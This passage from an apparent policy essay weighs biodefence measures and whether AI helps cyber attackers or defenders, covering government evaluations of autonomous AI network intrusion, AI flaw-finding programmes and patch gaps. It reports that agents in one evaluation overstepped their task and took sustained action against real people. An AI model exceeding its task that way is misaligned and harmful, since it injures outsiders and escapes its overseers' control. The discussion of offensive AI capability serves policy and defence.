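At assumed prices of $250 per filter unit and $200 per classroom each year for new filters and electricity, putting two units in each of 3 million classrooms would cost $1.5 billion to buy and $600 million a year to run. With the purchase spread over ten years, the total is $750 million a year, or $15 per pupil for 50 million pupils. If a parent's lost working day costs $200, the filters would pay for themselves by preventing one lost day a year for every 13 pupils, even if there were never a biological attack.

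Two ultraviolet fixtures per room at an assumed $1,000 each would cost $6 billion to buy. Before spending that much, the government should pay for a trial across several hundred schools, which might cost tens of millions of dollars. Portable filters could be in place within months of an order, whereas new ventilation systems usually can't be installed until an owner renovates the building.

### Vaccines, drugs and tests

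The viruses that infect people belong to about 25 families, and vaccines against related viruses often work in similar ways. Researchers can therefore develop a vaccine for one representative virus from each family, test it in people, and adapt it when a related virus appears. In 2018 Dimitrios Gouglas and colleagues estimated that getting at least one vaccine through early human trials for each of 11 epidemic diseases would cost $2.8 billion to $3.7 billion, including failures. That is about $300 million per disease, so 25 families would cost about $7.5 billion, or $750 million a year over ten years, not counting late trials and factories.

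The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), an international vaccine funder, aims to have a vaccine ready within 100 days of identifying a new epidemic threat, compared with about eleven months for Covid-19. Even in 100 days, ten cases could become ten million if infections double every five days. If masks and cleaner air stretch the doubling time to 20 days, ten cases become 320. Delivering doses takes longer still, although Operation Warp Speed, the American Covid-19 vaccine programme, shortened that delay by paying for production before trials had finished.

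American policy has partly moved the other way. In August 2025 the health department cancelled 22 projects worth almost $500 million that used mRNA, the technology behind the first Covid-19 vaccines. No other way of making vaccines has gone from a published genome to human trials faster.

Drugs can help before a vaccine exists, especially if hospitals can test them quickly. During Covid-19, a British trial in ordinary hospitals took about 100 days to show that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, cut deaths among patients on ventilators by a third. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues want major American hospitals to keep trial teams and contracts in place between emergencies. Funding this probably has a high marginal return, since the teams can test treatments for ordinary diseases in the meantime.

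For production, they propose a National Strategic Bio Readiness Reserve modelled on the Civil Reserve Air Fleet, in which airlines promise aircraft to the military for emergencies in return for peacetime government business. Biotechnology companies would likewise promise laboratories, computing power and factory space. A government can keep capacity available this way without building idle factories, but it should test the arrangement with real orders, because an unused promise is weak evidence of how fast a company could deliver.

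### Pathogen-agnostic defence or one product per agent?

| Defence | Attacker's advantage it reduces | What it leaves uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| Synthesis screening | Cheap access to materials, tolerance for failure | Agents from nature or existing laboratory stocks, suppliers outside the rules |
| Detection by sequencing | Speed of spread | People infected before the alarm, agents that don't spread |
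| Respirators | Speed of spread, number of threats | Anyone without a mask on, infection through food, skin or insects |
| Clean indoor air | Speed of spread, number of threats | Close contact, private homes, agents that don't travel through the air |
| Vaccines and drugs | Speed of spread, if ready early | Agents outside the chosen families, altered agents, people who refuse or can't take them |

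Screening orders limits how often an attacker can fail and try again, because a refused order takes time to replace and leaves a record for the police. Without screening, most failed attempts go unnoticed.

Buying a separate product for each agent would be too expensive. Early development alone would cost $300 million per product, or $450 billion for 1,500 known pathogens. A shorter list would cost less, but attackers could switch to agents that aren't on it. Preparing for whole families of viruses reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because toxins and bacteria need separate products and a vaccine for one virus may protect poorly against a relative.

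Pathogen-agnostic defences protect people only while they wear a mask or stay in a treated room, whereas a vaccine protects them wherever they go. A vaccine can also lower the risk of death for someone who becomes infected anyway.

Vaccines and physical protections such as cleaner air and masks make each other more useful. If each infected person would infect three others, a perfect vaccine alone has to reach two thirds of the population to stop the outbreak from growing. If cleaner air prevents 40 percent of transmissions and masks prevent 30 percent of the rest, each person infects only 1.26 others, and the vaccine has to reach 21 percent, which the first doses produced might cover. The required share would differ if people mixed unevenly, but a government would still gain from having both kinds of defence.

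### AI built for biodefence

In May 2026 OpenAI began offering selected developers of biological defences sponsored access to GPT-Rosalind, a life-science research model it had introduced in April. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*, developers can apply for access and launch support, while selected government agencies in the United States and allied countries can use the model for public health and biodefence. This is a form of differential access. OpenAI's *Rosalind Biodefense Program* lists epidemic modelling, disease surveillance and medical countermeasures among the uses that qualify for free access.

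The early partners show where AI might save time. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory is examining whether the model can help scientists choose better drug and vaccine candidates and connect simulations with laboratory results. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory intends to build the model into a system for screening altered enzymes. CEPI has access to the model for its 100-day vaccine work. OpenAI's announcement contains no measured results from any of them.

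AI will help vaccine development most if it shortens the slow steps. Moderna settled the design of its Covid-19 vaccine within about two days of seeing the virus's genome, so a model that made the design instant would have saved only about two days. A model that helped choose a better dose, recruit trial volunteers or fix a production problem could have saved weeks. Design may take months for a virus without a well-studied relative, so faster design could save much more time in that case.

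*Biodefense in the Intelligence Age*, OpenAI's June 2026 action plan, acknowledges that useful progress depends on laboratories, materials and manufacturing. It asks governments to fund places to test AI-supported work and the capacity to produce what succeeds. The plan covers respirators and clean air as well as drugs, and excludes dangerous gain-of-function research, meaning experiments that make pathogens more harmful. OpenAI wants measurements that separate promising demonstrations from proven progress. A public funder should also require these measurements, and have someone other than OpenAI make them.

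Other developers are building similar abilities. Axios reported in August that Anthropic's Claude had designed proteins that bind to 14 chosen targets, an important step in drug development. Anthropic does not offer such research abilities for general use in its most capable model, because they could also help someone develop a weapon. It is therefore sensible to fund an office that vets defensive researchers, since companies must otherwise either refuse honest scientists or decide for themselves whom to trust.

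### What the main plans put first

The most ambitious American plan is the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *The Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2021). It proposed spending about $10 billion a year to end the era of pandemic threats by 2030, and drew on more than 125 experts to choose 15 technology priorities. Seven concern detection, diagnosis and data, and four concern vaccines and drugs, including their manufacture and delivery. The other four are laboratory safety, measures against bad actors, better protective equipment, and suppressing transmission in buildings. If the money were split equally among the priorities, detection, diagnosis and data would get about $4.7 billion a year, while protective equipment and suppressing transmission in buildings would together get about $1.3 billion.

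In July 2026 the commission made AI the sixteenth priority. It wants money for AI that spots unusual disease patterns, speeds up countermeasures and helps trace the origin of an outbreak. It would also fund secure facilities to test AI models before release, ways to mark and trace AI-designed sequences, and screening that adapts as design tools improve. The commission calls commercial safeguards insufficient because open models run outside company oversight. It treats AI partly as a means of advancing the other 15 priorities. That is sensible, but it makes it harder to say what a separate AI budget should contain.

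RAND's August 2026 strategy (titled *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era*, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists) puts more weight on stopping attackers before they release a biological agent. Axios reports that its nine measures aim to manage access to dangerous information, disrupt access to materials, detect signs of misuse and deter attackers. Steph Guerra, who led the study, is especially concerned about open biological data and tools. She proposes tiered access so that only legitimate scientists can use the data most open to misuse, though this could slow research.

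Earlier work from RAND researchers explains why a strategy of this kind needs several layers. *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development* (Dettman, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) matched proposed measures to the steps an attacker must complete, and described practical measures as underdeveloped. Participants in the workshop that informed *Building Resilience Against Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Biological Threats* (Attal-Juncqua, Tarangelo and colleagues) then identified how each measure might fail and what it depends on. A budget office needs both pieces of information to judge whether a second layer adds protection or fails for the same reason as the first.

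*Deterrence by Resilience* covers everything from preventing an attack to recovering from one. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues argue that governments should pursue international rules but be sceptical that they will work, and so should also limit the damage an attack can do. Potential attackers would then have less reason to try. A distinctive proposal is to improve attribution, which means finding out whether an outbreak was natural, accidental or deliberate and where it came from. They would make FELIX, an intelligence research programme that looks for signs of genetic engineering, a permanent service. Attribution helps most against states that fear retaliation and does little to protect people already exposed.

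The plans agree on better screening and on using public health preparedness to make attacks less attractive. The commission puts more emphasis on detection and medicine, RAND on stopping potential attackers from obtaining the means to do harm, and Harvard on institutions that can respond. All of them give little attention to physical protection. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues mention protective equipment alongside tests, drugs and vaccines, but clean indoor air is not among their principal recommendations.

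That is a weakness, because physical protection is cheap compared with the sums under discussion. A first package could include a screening duty ($100 million a year), a hundred sequencing sites ($200 million), half-masks for essential workers ($200 million, or up to $580 million with powered respirators), classroom filters ($750 million) and early vaccine work on 25 virus families ($750 million). The total would be $2.0 billion to $2.4 billion a year, less than a quarter of the Apollo figure. Several of these prices are assumptions, but even at twice the price, the package would leave about half of the $10 billion for vaccine factories, late-stage trials and cleaner air in more buildings.

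## Does AI help cyber attackers or defenders more?

AI helps both attackers and defenders find software flaws faster, so it tends to help defenders more where customers install repairs quickly, and attackers more where they don't. A programmer can sometimes repair a flaw in an afternoon and send the repair to every customer that night, whereas a vaccine takes months to develop. But many customers take weeks to install the repair, and some never do.

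### The arguments on each side

In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) collected nine arguments that AI favours attackers and nine that it favours defenders. He did not try to decide which it helps more overall.

Those who think AI helps attackers more argue that attackers need only one success, while defenders must stop every attempt. Attackers also choose their target, timing and goal. Defenders have to keep services running, so they can't switch off a system every time something looks odd, and their changes often need approval from several departments. AI adds most to the advantage of needing only one success, because a program can try thousands of targets with little extra effort.

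Failed attacks can harm the attacker, although people often claim they don't. Lohn points out that more attempts give defenders more chances to notice an attacker, trace the attack to its source and disrupt the equipment behind it. Being noticed matters less to a criminal whose government protects him than to a spy who spent a year preparing one operation.

The defenders' main advantage is that they own the system. They decide which programs run on it, who may log in and what connects to the internet, and they can test all this before the system goes live. When one defender finds a flaw, the fix can go to everyone who uses the same software. Attackers who share their tools, by contrast, risk exposing them to defenders. AI could strengthen or weaken each of these advantages, as this table based on Lohn's review shows.

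| Defenders' advantage | How AI could strengthen it | How AI could weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| They design the system | Small organisations get expert help with security settings | Attackers trick the AI that manages the settings |
| They can limit the damage, with backups and manual controls | AI searches a large organisation for risks that staff have missed | Employers remove manual controls, and staff forget how to use them |
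| They can watch their own network | AI reads records that staff have no time to read | Attackers disguise their activity to deceive the AI |
| They can run large AI models on their own machines | An intruder who uses as much computing power risks detection | Attackers can still search public code on their own machines |
| An attacker must get past several barriers | AI sets up and monitors more barriers | Attackers make more attempts, and make them faster |
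| There are more defenders than attackers | AI systems share discoveries automatically | More people become able to attack |
| An attack takes time to prepare | Any stage that stays slow still delays the whole attack | Preparation shrinks from months to days |

The answer depends largely on how many software flaws are left to find. According to Lohn, the common wisdom is that the best attackers can get into any target given enough time. If that is true, expert AI attackers would often beat expert AI defenders, provided there is a steady supply of undiscovered flaws. If AI helps defenders find most of those flaws, or write software they can prove secure, even a superhuman attacker could run out of openings. Lohn's earlier work found estimates of the cost of an attack that differed by a factor of a million, so cost figures can't settle the question.

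### What AI can do in attack tests

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) gives AI models short hacking tasks and estimates how long a human expert would need for each, though it timed real experts on just over a third of them. A model's time horizon is the length of task that it completes 80 percent of the time. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, reported that the horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. That estimate dated from February, and the previous November's had been eight months. The change raised the implied growth from almost threefold a year to almost sixfold. Two newer models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then beat both trends.

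These figures are less precise than they look. Only six of the tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and the newest models solve nearly all of them, so the tasks can no longer measure those models properly. AISI also limits how much text a model may process on each task, which keeps the results comparable over time but understates what the models can do. But data from METR, a research non-profit, imply a doubling time of 4.2 months for software tasks in general, so the fast growth is probably not specific to AISI's tasks.

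A real break-in takes many steps in a row. To test whether AI can carry out such a sequence, AISI built The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 computers, according to The Decoder. The AI starts inside the network without login details. In April 2026, Mythos Preview finished 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, according to Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*. It also solved 73 percent of AISI's separate expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

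In May a newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. With so few attempts, the rise from three to six could be due to chance. It also finished a second simulation in 3 of 10 attempts, which is better evidence of progress because no model had solved that simulation before. Both simulations used small networks that nobody was defending.

AISI then built a harder network called Zero Energy, which imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research. It has stronger security and no planted way in. AISI published the results on 1 December in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the research systems in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its runs that were not cut short. The older GPT-5.6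 Sol failed every time.

The median run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. AISI had spent five months designing, building and securing the network (The Jakarta Post, *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test*, 2026).

Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several reasons to interpret the results cautiously. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and a configuration error gave the models more access at the start than intended. The network's computers had automatic protection, but no security team or AI system responded to the intrusion. However, the network had none of the neglected old systems that make many real companies easier to attack, and a human helper or a bigger budget might have improved the models' performance. AISI regards the results as a minimum.

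Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warned that the result does not prove AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. The test also gives no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. But Haigh thinks it is possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own.

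*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that evaluates AI models' security risks, describes tests on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63 percent of the easy challenges, 30 percent of the medium ones and 39 percent of the hard ones, compared with 14, 15 and 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any in the top category. Both models did slightly better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, so the labels are a poor guide to how difficult the challenges are for AI.

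The low cost per run may matter more to criminals than the success rate. Suppose a gang attacks 1,000 companies at $168 each, and assume for illustration that it breaks into ten and collects $100,000 from each. It would spend $168,000 and take in $1 million. The real cost would be higher, because the gang would first need a foothold in each network and a capable model without working safeguards, and it would also risk arrest.

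### What has happened outside the tests

The NCSC has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears*. In November an attack disrupted some online services at Britain's benefits department. The prime minister told a parliamentary committee that AI tools appeared to have enabled it, but investigators have not yet confirmed this. Across AI-assisted attacks more widely, the NCSC found that the attackers used old weaknesses and did nothing ordinary attackers couldn't do. The new features were speed, persistence and low cost.

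This fits the view of Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, who blames much of the danger on "tech on the cheap" and weaknesses that organisations have tolerated for too long (*NCSC Chief Warns of AI Ransomware Threat to UK Critical Infrastructure*, Infosecurity Magazine). The NCSC expects AI-powered malicious software to be used in ransomware attacks on power stations, airports or hospitals by 2028.

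ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'* gives the NCSC's figures for the year to August 2026. The agency received 1,831 reports of attacks, helped with 337 and classed 80 as nationally significant. These figures can't isolate the effect of AI, because they end before the recent rise and include only reported attacks. But they do show that 88 percent of incidents at large organisations began in one of four ways, including phishing and the misuse of valid accounts, and even perfect software would not stop an attacker who logs in with a stolen password.

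AI agents also entered real computer systems without permission in 2026, so an attack may have no human attacker. In August AISI disclosed that agents in one of its cyber tests had gone beyond their task and taken sustained action against real people. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute had given the agents internet access to match the tools a real attacker would have, and that other organisations had had similar incidents. AISI paused its riskiest tests, tightened its controls on internet access and added live monitoring. By October it had resumed most of its testing.

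Such incidents weaken two of the defenders' advantages on Lohn's list: attackers fear retaliation, and attacking is illegitimate. Arrests and sanctions can't deter an agent whose operator never intended an attack, although legal liability might make operators more careful. Strong login checks and network monitoring still protect the target, whether or not a person directed the intrusion.

### How many flaws AI finds and who repairs them

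AI can also help defenders find and repair software flaws. In a US defence research agency (DARPA) contest that ended in August 2025, AI systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted and patched 43 of them. They also found 18 real flaws and wrote patches for 11.

The Firefox web browser is one of the clearest cases from 2026 of AI helping defenders. Early in the year, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 searched its code for two weeks. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, confirmed 22 security flaws, rated 14 of them high severity and fixed most of them in its next version. In April, Mozilla released a version that fixed 271 more flaws, which Mythos Preview had found. Most users received the fixes through an automatic update.

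The two counts come from searches of different sizes, so they don't measure how much the models improved. But the second search found over 200 flaws soon after the first, so the first must have left many undiscovered. Other programs of the same age with fewer maintainers are unlikely to be more secure.

Anthropic also used Mythos Preview to search other widely used programs, and in April it reported thousands of serious flaws. In Anthropic's own review of 198 of the reports, experts agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89 percent of cases. Fewer than 1 percent of the flaws had been repaired at that point, but the count was early, and many of the people responsible for the code had only just heard about the flaws or had not heard yet. Even so, AI seems able to find flaws much faster than people can repair them.

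Volunteers maintain much of the world's free software, and they have to check every report of a security flaw before they can fix it. In January 2026 the maintainers of curl, a data-transfer program built into a huge number of devices, stopped paying for reports of flaws after receiving a large number of worthless ones written by AI. Better models make fewer false reports, but a volunteer who receives 50 real ones in a week still has to repair 50 flaws. Until those flaws are repaired, anyone else with a similar model may find them too.

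### The patch gap

The patch gap has two parts. First, the software's maker has to learn about the flaw, write a patch and test it. Then every organisation that uses the software has to install the patch. The second part is often more dangerous, because by then the flaw is public and attackers know that slow organisations still have it.

Mandiant, a Google-owned security company, found that attackers took an average of 63 days to start exploiting a newly disclosed flaw in 2018 and 2019, but only five days in 2023. Verizon's 2025 data breach report found that organisations fully repaired only about 54 percent of flaws in firewalls and similar internet-facing devices during the year, and that the median repair took 32 days. The two companies studied different sets of flaws, but their figures suggest that a typical organisation is exposed for about 27 days.

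If AI let attackers strike on the day of disclosure, those 27 days would become 32. If AI helped the organisation install the repair within a week, they would shrink to two. Attackers were already so fast in 2023 that AI could save them only a few more days, whereas it could save defenders weeks. This is the best reason to think AI could help defenders more, provided they use it to speed up installation as well as discovery.

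AI also increases the number of flaws found. Suppose an organisation faces 10 serious flaws a year and is exposed to each for 27 days, or 270 days in total. If AI raises the number of flaws to 50, the total rises to 1,350 days. To get back to 270, the organisation would have to install each repair within about ten days, or about five if attackers strike immediately. So a successful programme to find flaws can leave organisations that are slow to install repairs worse off.

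The NCSC now advises organisations to repair flaws within hours, not days, but haste has risks. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, which grounded flights and disrupted hospitals. Careful organisations test each repair on a few machines first, and a factory or hospital ward may have to wait for a scheduled shutdown. AI can do some of the testing, but staff still have to decide when they can switch off equipment such as intensive care monitors.

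Someone must also warn the owners of the affected machines. After researchers disclosed a set of flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites, the NCSC sent British organisations 110,000 notifications and alerts, according to Infosecurity Magazine. These help only if the recipients read them and have the time and skill to act.

In its summary of Lohn's review, CSET similarly says that defenders can gain more from AI than attackers if AI does its tasks reliably and defenders keep up with the faster discovery of flaws. Defenders can then use their ability to slow intruders down, for instance by requiring a person's approval before anyone deletes or copies a large number of files. CSET considers this outcome far from guaranteed.

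### Why organisations can face opposite balances

Mozilla owns its code, employs security engineers and can update most copies of Firefox automatically. When AI finds a flaw in Firefox, Mozilla can usually fix it within weeks, which leaves attackers with one fewer way in. A small water utility, by contrast, can't change the code in its pumps' control systems, the manufacturer may no longer support them, and its only computer technician has other duties. When AI finds a flaw in those systems, the utility may stay exposed for years.

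In May 2025 the NCSC warned of a growing divide between organisations that can keep pace with AI-enabled threats and those that cannot. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* reports that a year later the agency expected attackers to use AI by 2028 to exploit known flaws in old technology on a large scale. Many old systems in the energy sector were never meant to connect to the internet.

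Attackers make the divide worse by switching to the organisations that fall behind, because these become easier targets. Attacks on the organisations least able to cope with them can therefore increase even as the average security of a country's networks improves.

Lohn describes a more hopeful possibility, in which widely available expert-level AI lets a small organisation protect itself as well as a large company does now. The small organisation might even be harder to attack than the large company, because it has fewer machines and connections to defend. This seems most likely for small organisations that rent their software from a large provider. A clinic that uses hosted email, for example, gets the provider's fixes automatically, although its staff must still protect their passwords. Such protection seems much less likely for a utility with 20-year-old equipment, because the best advice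 may be to replace the equipment.

So which side AI helps depends more on who can change an organisation's software, and how soon the change reaches its machines, than on the organisation's size.

### The transition and the long run

Most software in use today was written before AI could search it thoroughly for flaws, so attackers and defenders are both starting on a backlog of old ones. During this transition, the balance depends on who searches first and how fast flaws are fixed. AI companies can give defenders a lead by restricting access to their best models, but other developers later release models of similar ability for anyone to download. According to Help Net Security, the NCSC's Haigh estimates this delay at four to six months, based on AISI's reporting, and expects models with Astra's cyber abilities to be openly available during 2027.

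Differential access helps organisations that already patch quickly the most. With a lead of four to six months, a company that installs patches within ten days can go through 12 to 18 rounds of searching for flaws and fixing them before attackers have an equivalent model. A hospital that replaces its scanners every ten years can do almost nothing in that time except disconnect the most exposed machines and check its backups.

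In the long run, defenders could use the best available AI to find and fix flaws in new software before releasing it, leaving little for attackers with the same tools to find. This is the later stage of Garfinkel and Dafoe's scaling model, but it may never arrive if AI also speeds up the writing of new, flawed code. CSET expects AI to make the digital world larger and more complex, and warns that AI components are often vulnerable themselves.

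Repeated searches of the same program would give some early evidence of which side AI helps more. If each stronger model finds fewer new serious flaws in Firefox than the last, defenders are probably working through the backlog. If the number stays high, either the backlog is very large or new code keeps adding to it, and attackers will keep finding openings. For a water utility, a better early sign would be the number of unsupported machines still connected to the internet, because fixing browser flaws does not protect those machines.

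## Which cyber defences are worth buying?

Public money for cyber defence is best spent getting security fixes onto machines that their owners, such as small hospitals and water utilities, would otherwise leave exposed. These organisations can underspend on security even when they budget sensibly, because much of the harm from an attack falls on other people.

### Why organisations spend too little

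In 2002 Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb of the University of Maryland worked out how much a firm should spend to protect a computer system. If the firm spends nothing, it suffers a breach with probability v. A breach costs it L, so its expected loss is vL. Spending z lowers the probability to S, and the firm should choose the z that makes S × L + z as small as possible. Gordon and Loeb assumed that each extra dollar helps less than the one before, and they tried two formulas:

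S = v/(αz + 1)^β and S = v^(αz + 1)

Here α and β measure how well security spending works. With either formula, the best amount to spend is at most 1/e (about 37 percent) of the expected loss.

A hospital that expects to lose $2 million a year should therefore spend at most about $740,000. Suppose the second formula applies and α has the value that justifies the most spending. Spending $740,000 then cuts the hospital's expected loss to about the same amount. Suppose also that patients and neighbouring hospitals expect to lose another $6 million a year from the same attacks. The best budget for the hospital alone is still $740,000, but the best budget for everyone together is about $1.76 million. Spending the extra $1 million or so would prevent about $2.2 million of expected loss, three quarters of it to the patients and neighbouring hospitals.

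A cyberattack on one hospital can also strain others nearby. Christian Dameff and colleagues found that ambulance arrivals at two neighbouring emergency departments rose by 35 percent when ransomware shut down a San Diego hospital group in 2021.

The 37 percent figure is a ceiling, and many firms should spend much less. The ceiling also depends on the formulas used, and Jan Willemson later found others, meeting similar conditions, that justify spending half of the expected loss or more. The second formula also implies, oddly, that a firm almost certain to suffer a breach should spend almost nothing, because protection barely helps it. A water utility with pumps that nobody can patch is in roughly this position, and spending more on security software would do it little good.

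### Finding and repairing flaws in shared code

Most commercial software contains open-source code, which anyone can read, use and change without paying. A repair to that code helps every user, so no single user has much reason to pay for it.

DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge tested whether AI could find and patch software flaws cheaply. In the August 2025 final, seven teams' systems searched 54 million lines of code without human help and patched 43 of 70 planted flaws. The average task cost about $152, and the average patch took 45 minutes. Prizes for the two-year contest came to about $29.5 million. However, the contest left out the slowest steps, since volunteers didn't have to approve the patches for the planted flaws and hospitals didn't have to install them.

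Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which began in April 2026, does depend on those steps. It gave Mythos Preview to organisations that build or maintain important software. According to Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing*, the launch partners include Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and the company promised up to $100 million in credits for using the model and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations to the first 50, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

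The partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. That number comes from a survey of some of the partners, and outsiders can't check it. In June, Schneier (2026) complained in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* that almost none of the reported flaws had a patch and that Anthropic would not release the details.

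There is better data on Anthropic's own search of open-source code. Anthropic (2026) gives these totals for 2 November:

| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Candidates found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Judged real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, some without outside review | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

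Maintainers have patched about 12 percent of the flaws reported to them. That share may rise, because some of the reports date only from the end of October. But in May, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported patches for 75 of 530 serious flaws, or 14 percent, and expected many more soon. The two figures cover different mixes of flaws, but they give no sign that patching is catching up with the reports.

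*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security company VulnCheck, gives an even lower count of 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger. Poireault (2026) reported that number as the project's result in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. On either count, most of the reported flaws are still open.

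VulnCheck also doubts that the flaws matter much, since attackers have used only 2 of the 442 catalogued flaws it credits to Anthropic. This is weak evidence of safety, because many of the flaws were discovered recently and a flaw that maintainers fix before publication is less useful to an attacker. VulnCheck's figures for curl are more troubling, because curl's maintainers rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's scanning service and confirmed only six, all of low severity. This shows how much work unchecked reports can create for maintainers. It doesn't contradict the 94 percent accuracy of the findings that outside firms reviewed, because the scanning service leaves the checking to maintainers.

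Cyber defence is now limited by how much time skilled people have to check and repair code. Serious flaws in open-source software took two weeks on average to patch, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Companies using a publicly available Claude model patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic attributes the difference largely to these companies fixing their own code, whereas open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers.

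A government could pay the volunteers to fix these flaws. If each repair costs $10,000 in labour, which is only an assumption, fixing all 5,087 reported flaws would cost about $51 million. If all 37,966 candidates were real, the total would be about $380 million. Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency already pays maintainers, though on a much smaller scale. Such a programme should start with people who already look after the code, because a newcomer could be malicious. In 2024 a stranger hid a back door in XZ Utils, a widely used compression program, after spending about two years winning the trust of its overworked maintainer.

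Maintainers can also protect against undiscovered flaws by putting code out of attackers' reach. TechRadar's *Claude flags nearly 500 worrying open source security issues* describes a search of 25 open-source projects for code that strangers could reach unnecessarily. After receiving the findings, the maintainers of OpenSSH, a program for remote logins, released a version in which people who haven't logged in can no longer reach about 20 percent of the code. The change protects users once they install that version.

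### The American clearinghouse

Security teams that search the same code with similar tools find many of the same flaws. VulnCheck counted two duplicates in Anthropic's ledger in September and more than 1,600 in November. Each duplicate wastes the time of whoever has to check it.

President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), addresses this problem. It gave the Treasury 30 days to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse with the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA, the civilian cyber security agency. The clearinghouse, which companies join voluntarily, is supposed to stop teams from duplicating each other's searches, confirm that flaws are real, and decide which patches should come first.

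In July, the White House (2026) launched Gold Eagle, an AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse, using the government's existing powers and resources. It claimed the system would patch flaws at unprecedented speed and scale. In *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026), experts called the government's promises overblown but thought Gold Eagle could help organisations decide what to patch first. Their assessment seems about right, because a shared priority list is useful to a utility with one technician, but the technician still has to do the patching.

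The funding is misdirected. The order directs budget officials to look for existing grants that could go to developers of AI tools for detecting flaws, but it mentions no grants for the maintainers who have to repair those flaws.

Gold Eagle also needs companies to share information about unfixed flaws. According to GovCIO Media's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense*, its success depends on whether they trust it enough to do so. A list of unfixed flaws in critical software would be a valuable target for attackers. Cybernews' *Treasury, CIA, ODNI, FBI hacked* reports that intruders got into some systems at the Treasury's financial crimes bureau in November. There is no public evidence that they reached the clearinghouse's data, but companies could still reasonably ask how the Treasury stores the flaws they report.

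### Early access for defenders

Project Glasswing is an example of differential access, since its members could use Mythos Preview months before models of similar ability were openly available. On 6 October Anthropic replaced it with a larger programme. CNA describes three tiers:

| Tier | Permitted work | Who can join |
|---|---|---|
| Defense | Responding to attacks, analysing malicious software | Security teams, infrastructure operators, open-source maintainers, researchers with a record of reporting flaws |
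| Red Team | The above, plus authorised test attacks | Organisations only |
| Specialized | Work with the fewest restrictions | A small group authorised to test systems such as power grids, flight systems and bank transfers, vetted with the US government |

OpenAI's equivalent is Daybreak. The public version of GPT-6 Astra refuses advanced hacking requests, and OpenAI plans to use Daybreak to widen access and relax those restrictions for defenders.

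Under the executive order, developers can also voluntarily let the government use a powerful new model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. The government and the developer then choose those partners together. The order expressly rules out a compulsory licence for new models.

People disagree about who should count as a defender. Test attacks require the same skills as real ones, so a company can't tell from a request alone whether to trust the person making it. Judging people by the flaws they have already reported is reasonable, but it shuts out talented newcomers. The rule that only organisations may run test attacks shuts out independent researchers, who find many flaws.

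Nationality is a harder problem still. A hospital in Brazil needs protection as much as one in Ohio, but an American company that vets its users with the American government will find it easier to approve the one in Ohio. Paris Peace Forum's *Unlocking Public-Interest Research on Cyber-Capable AI* (2026) argues that most governments rely on the goodwill of foreign developers to understand the risk, and that outside researchers work under arrangements the developers can withdraw. The NSA, which decides which models fall under the order, also breaks into foreign computer systems, so other countries may reasonably see its early access as help for an attacker.

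The order also calls for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities to have access to security tools, including the most powerful models where appropriate. Access alone would do little for a hospital with no security staff. The government would do better to buy access for companies that protect many small organisations, and to pay for it only where someone is available to install the fixes.

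### Rewriting old code

Much of the world's basic software is written in C or C++, which let a faulty program read or change memory it should not touch. Attackers have long used these errors to take control of machines. Microsoft and Google have each traced about 70 percent of the serious flaws in major products to such errors. Newer languages such as Rust prevent most of them before the program runs.

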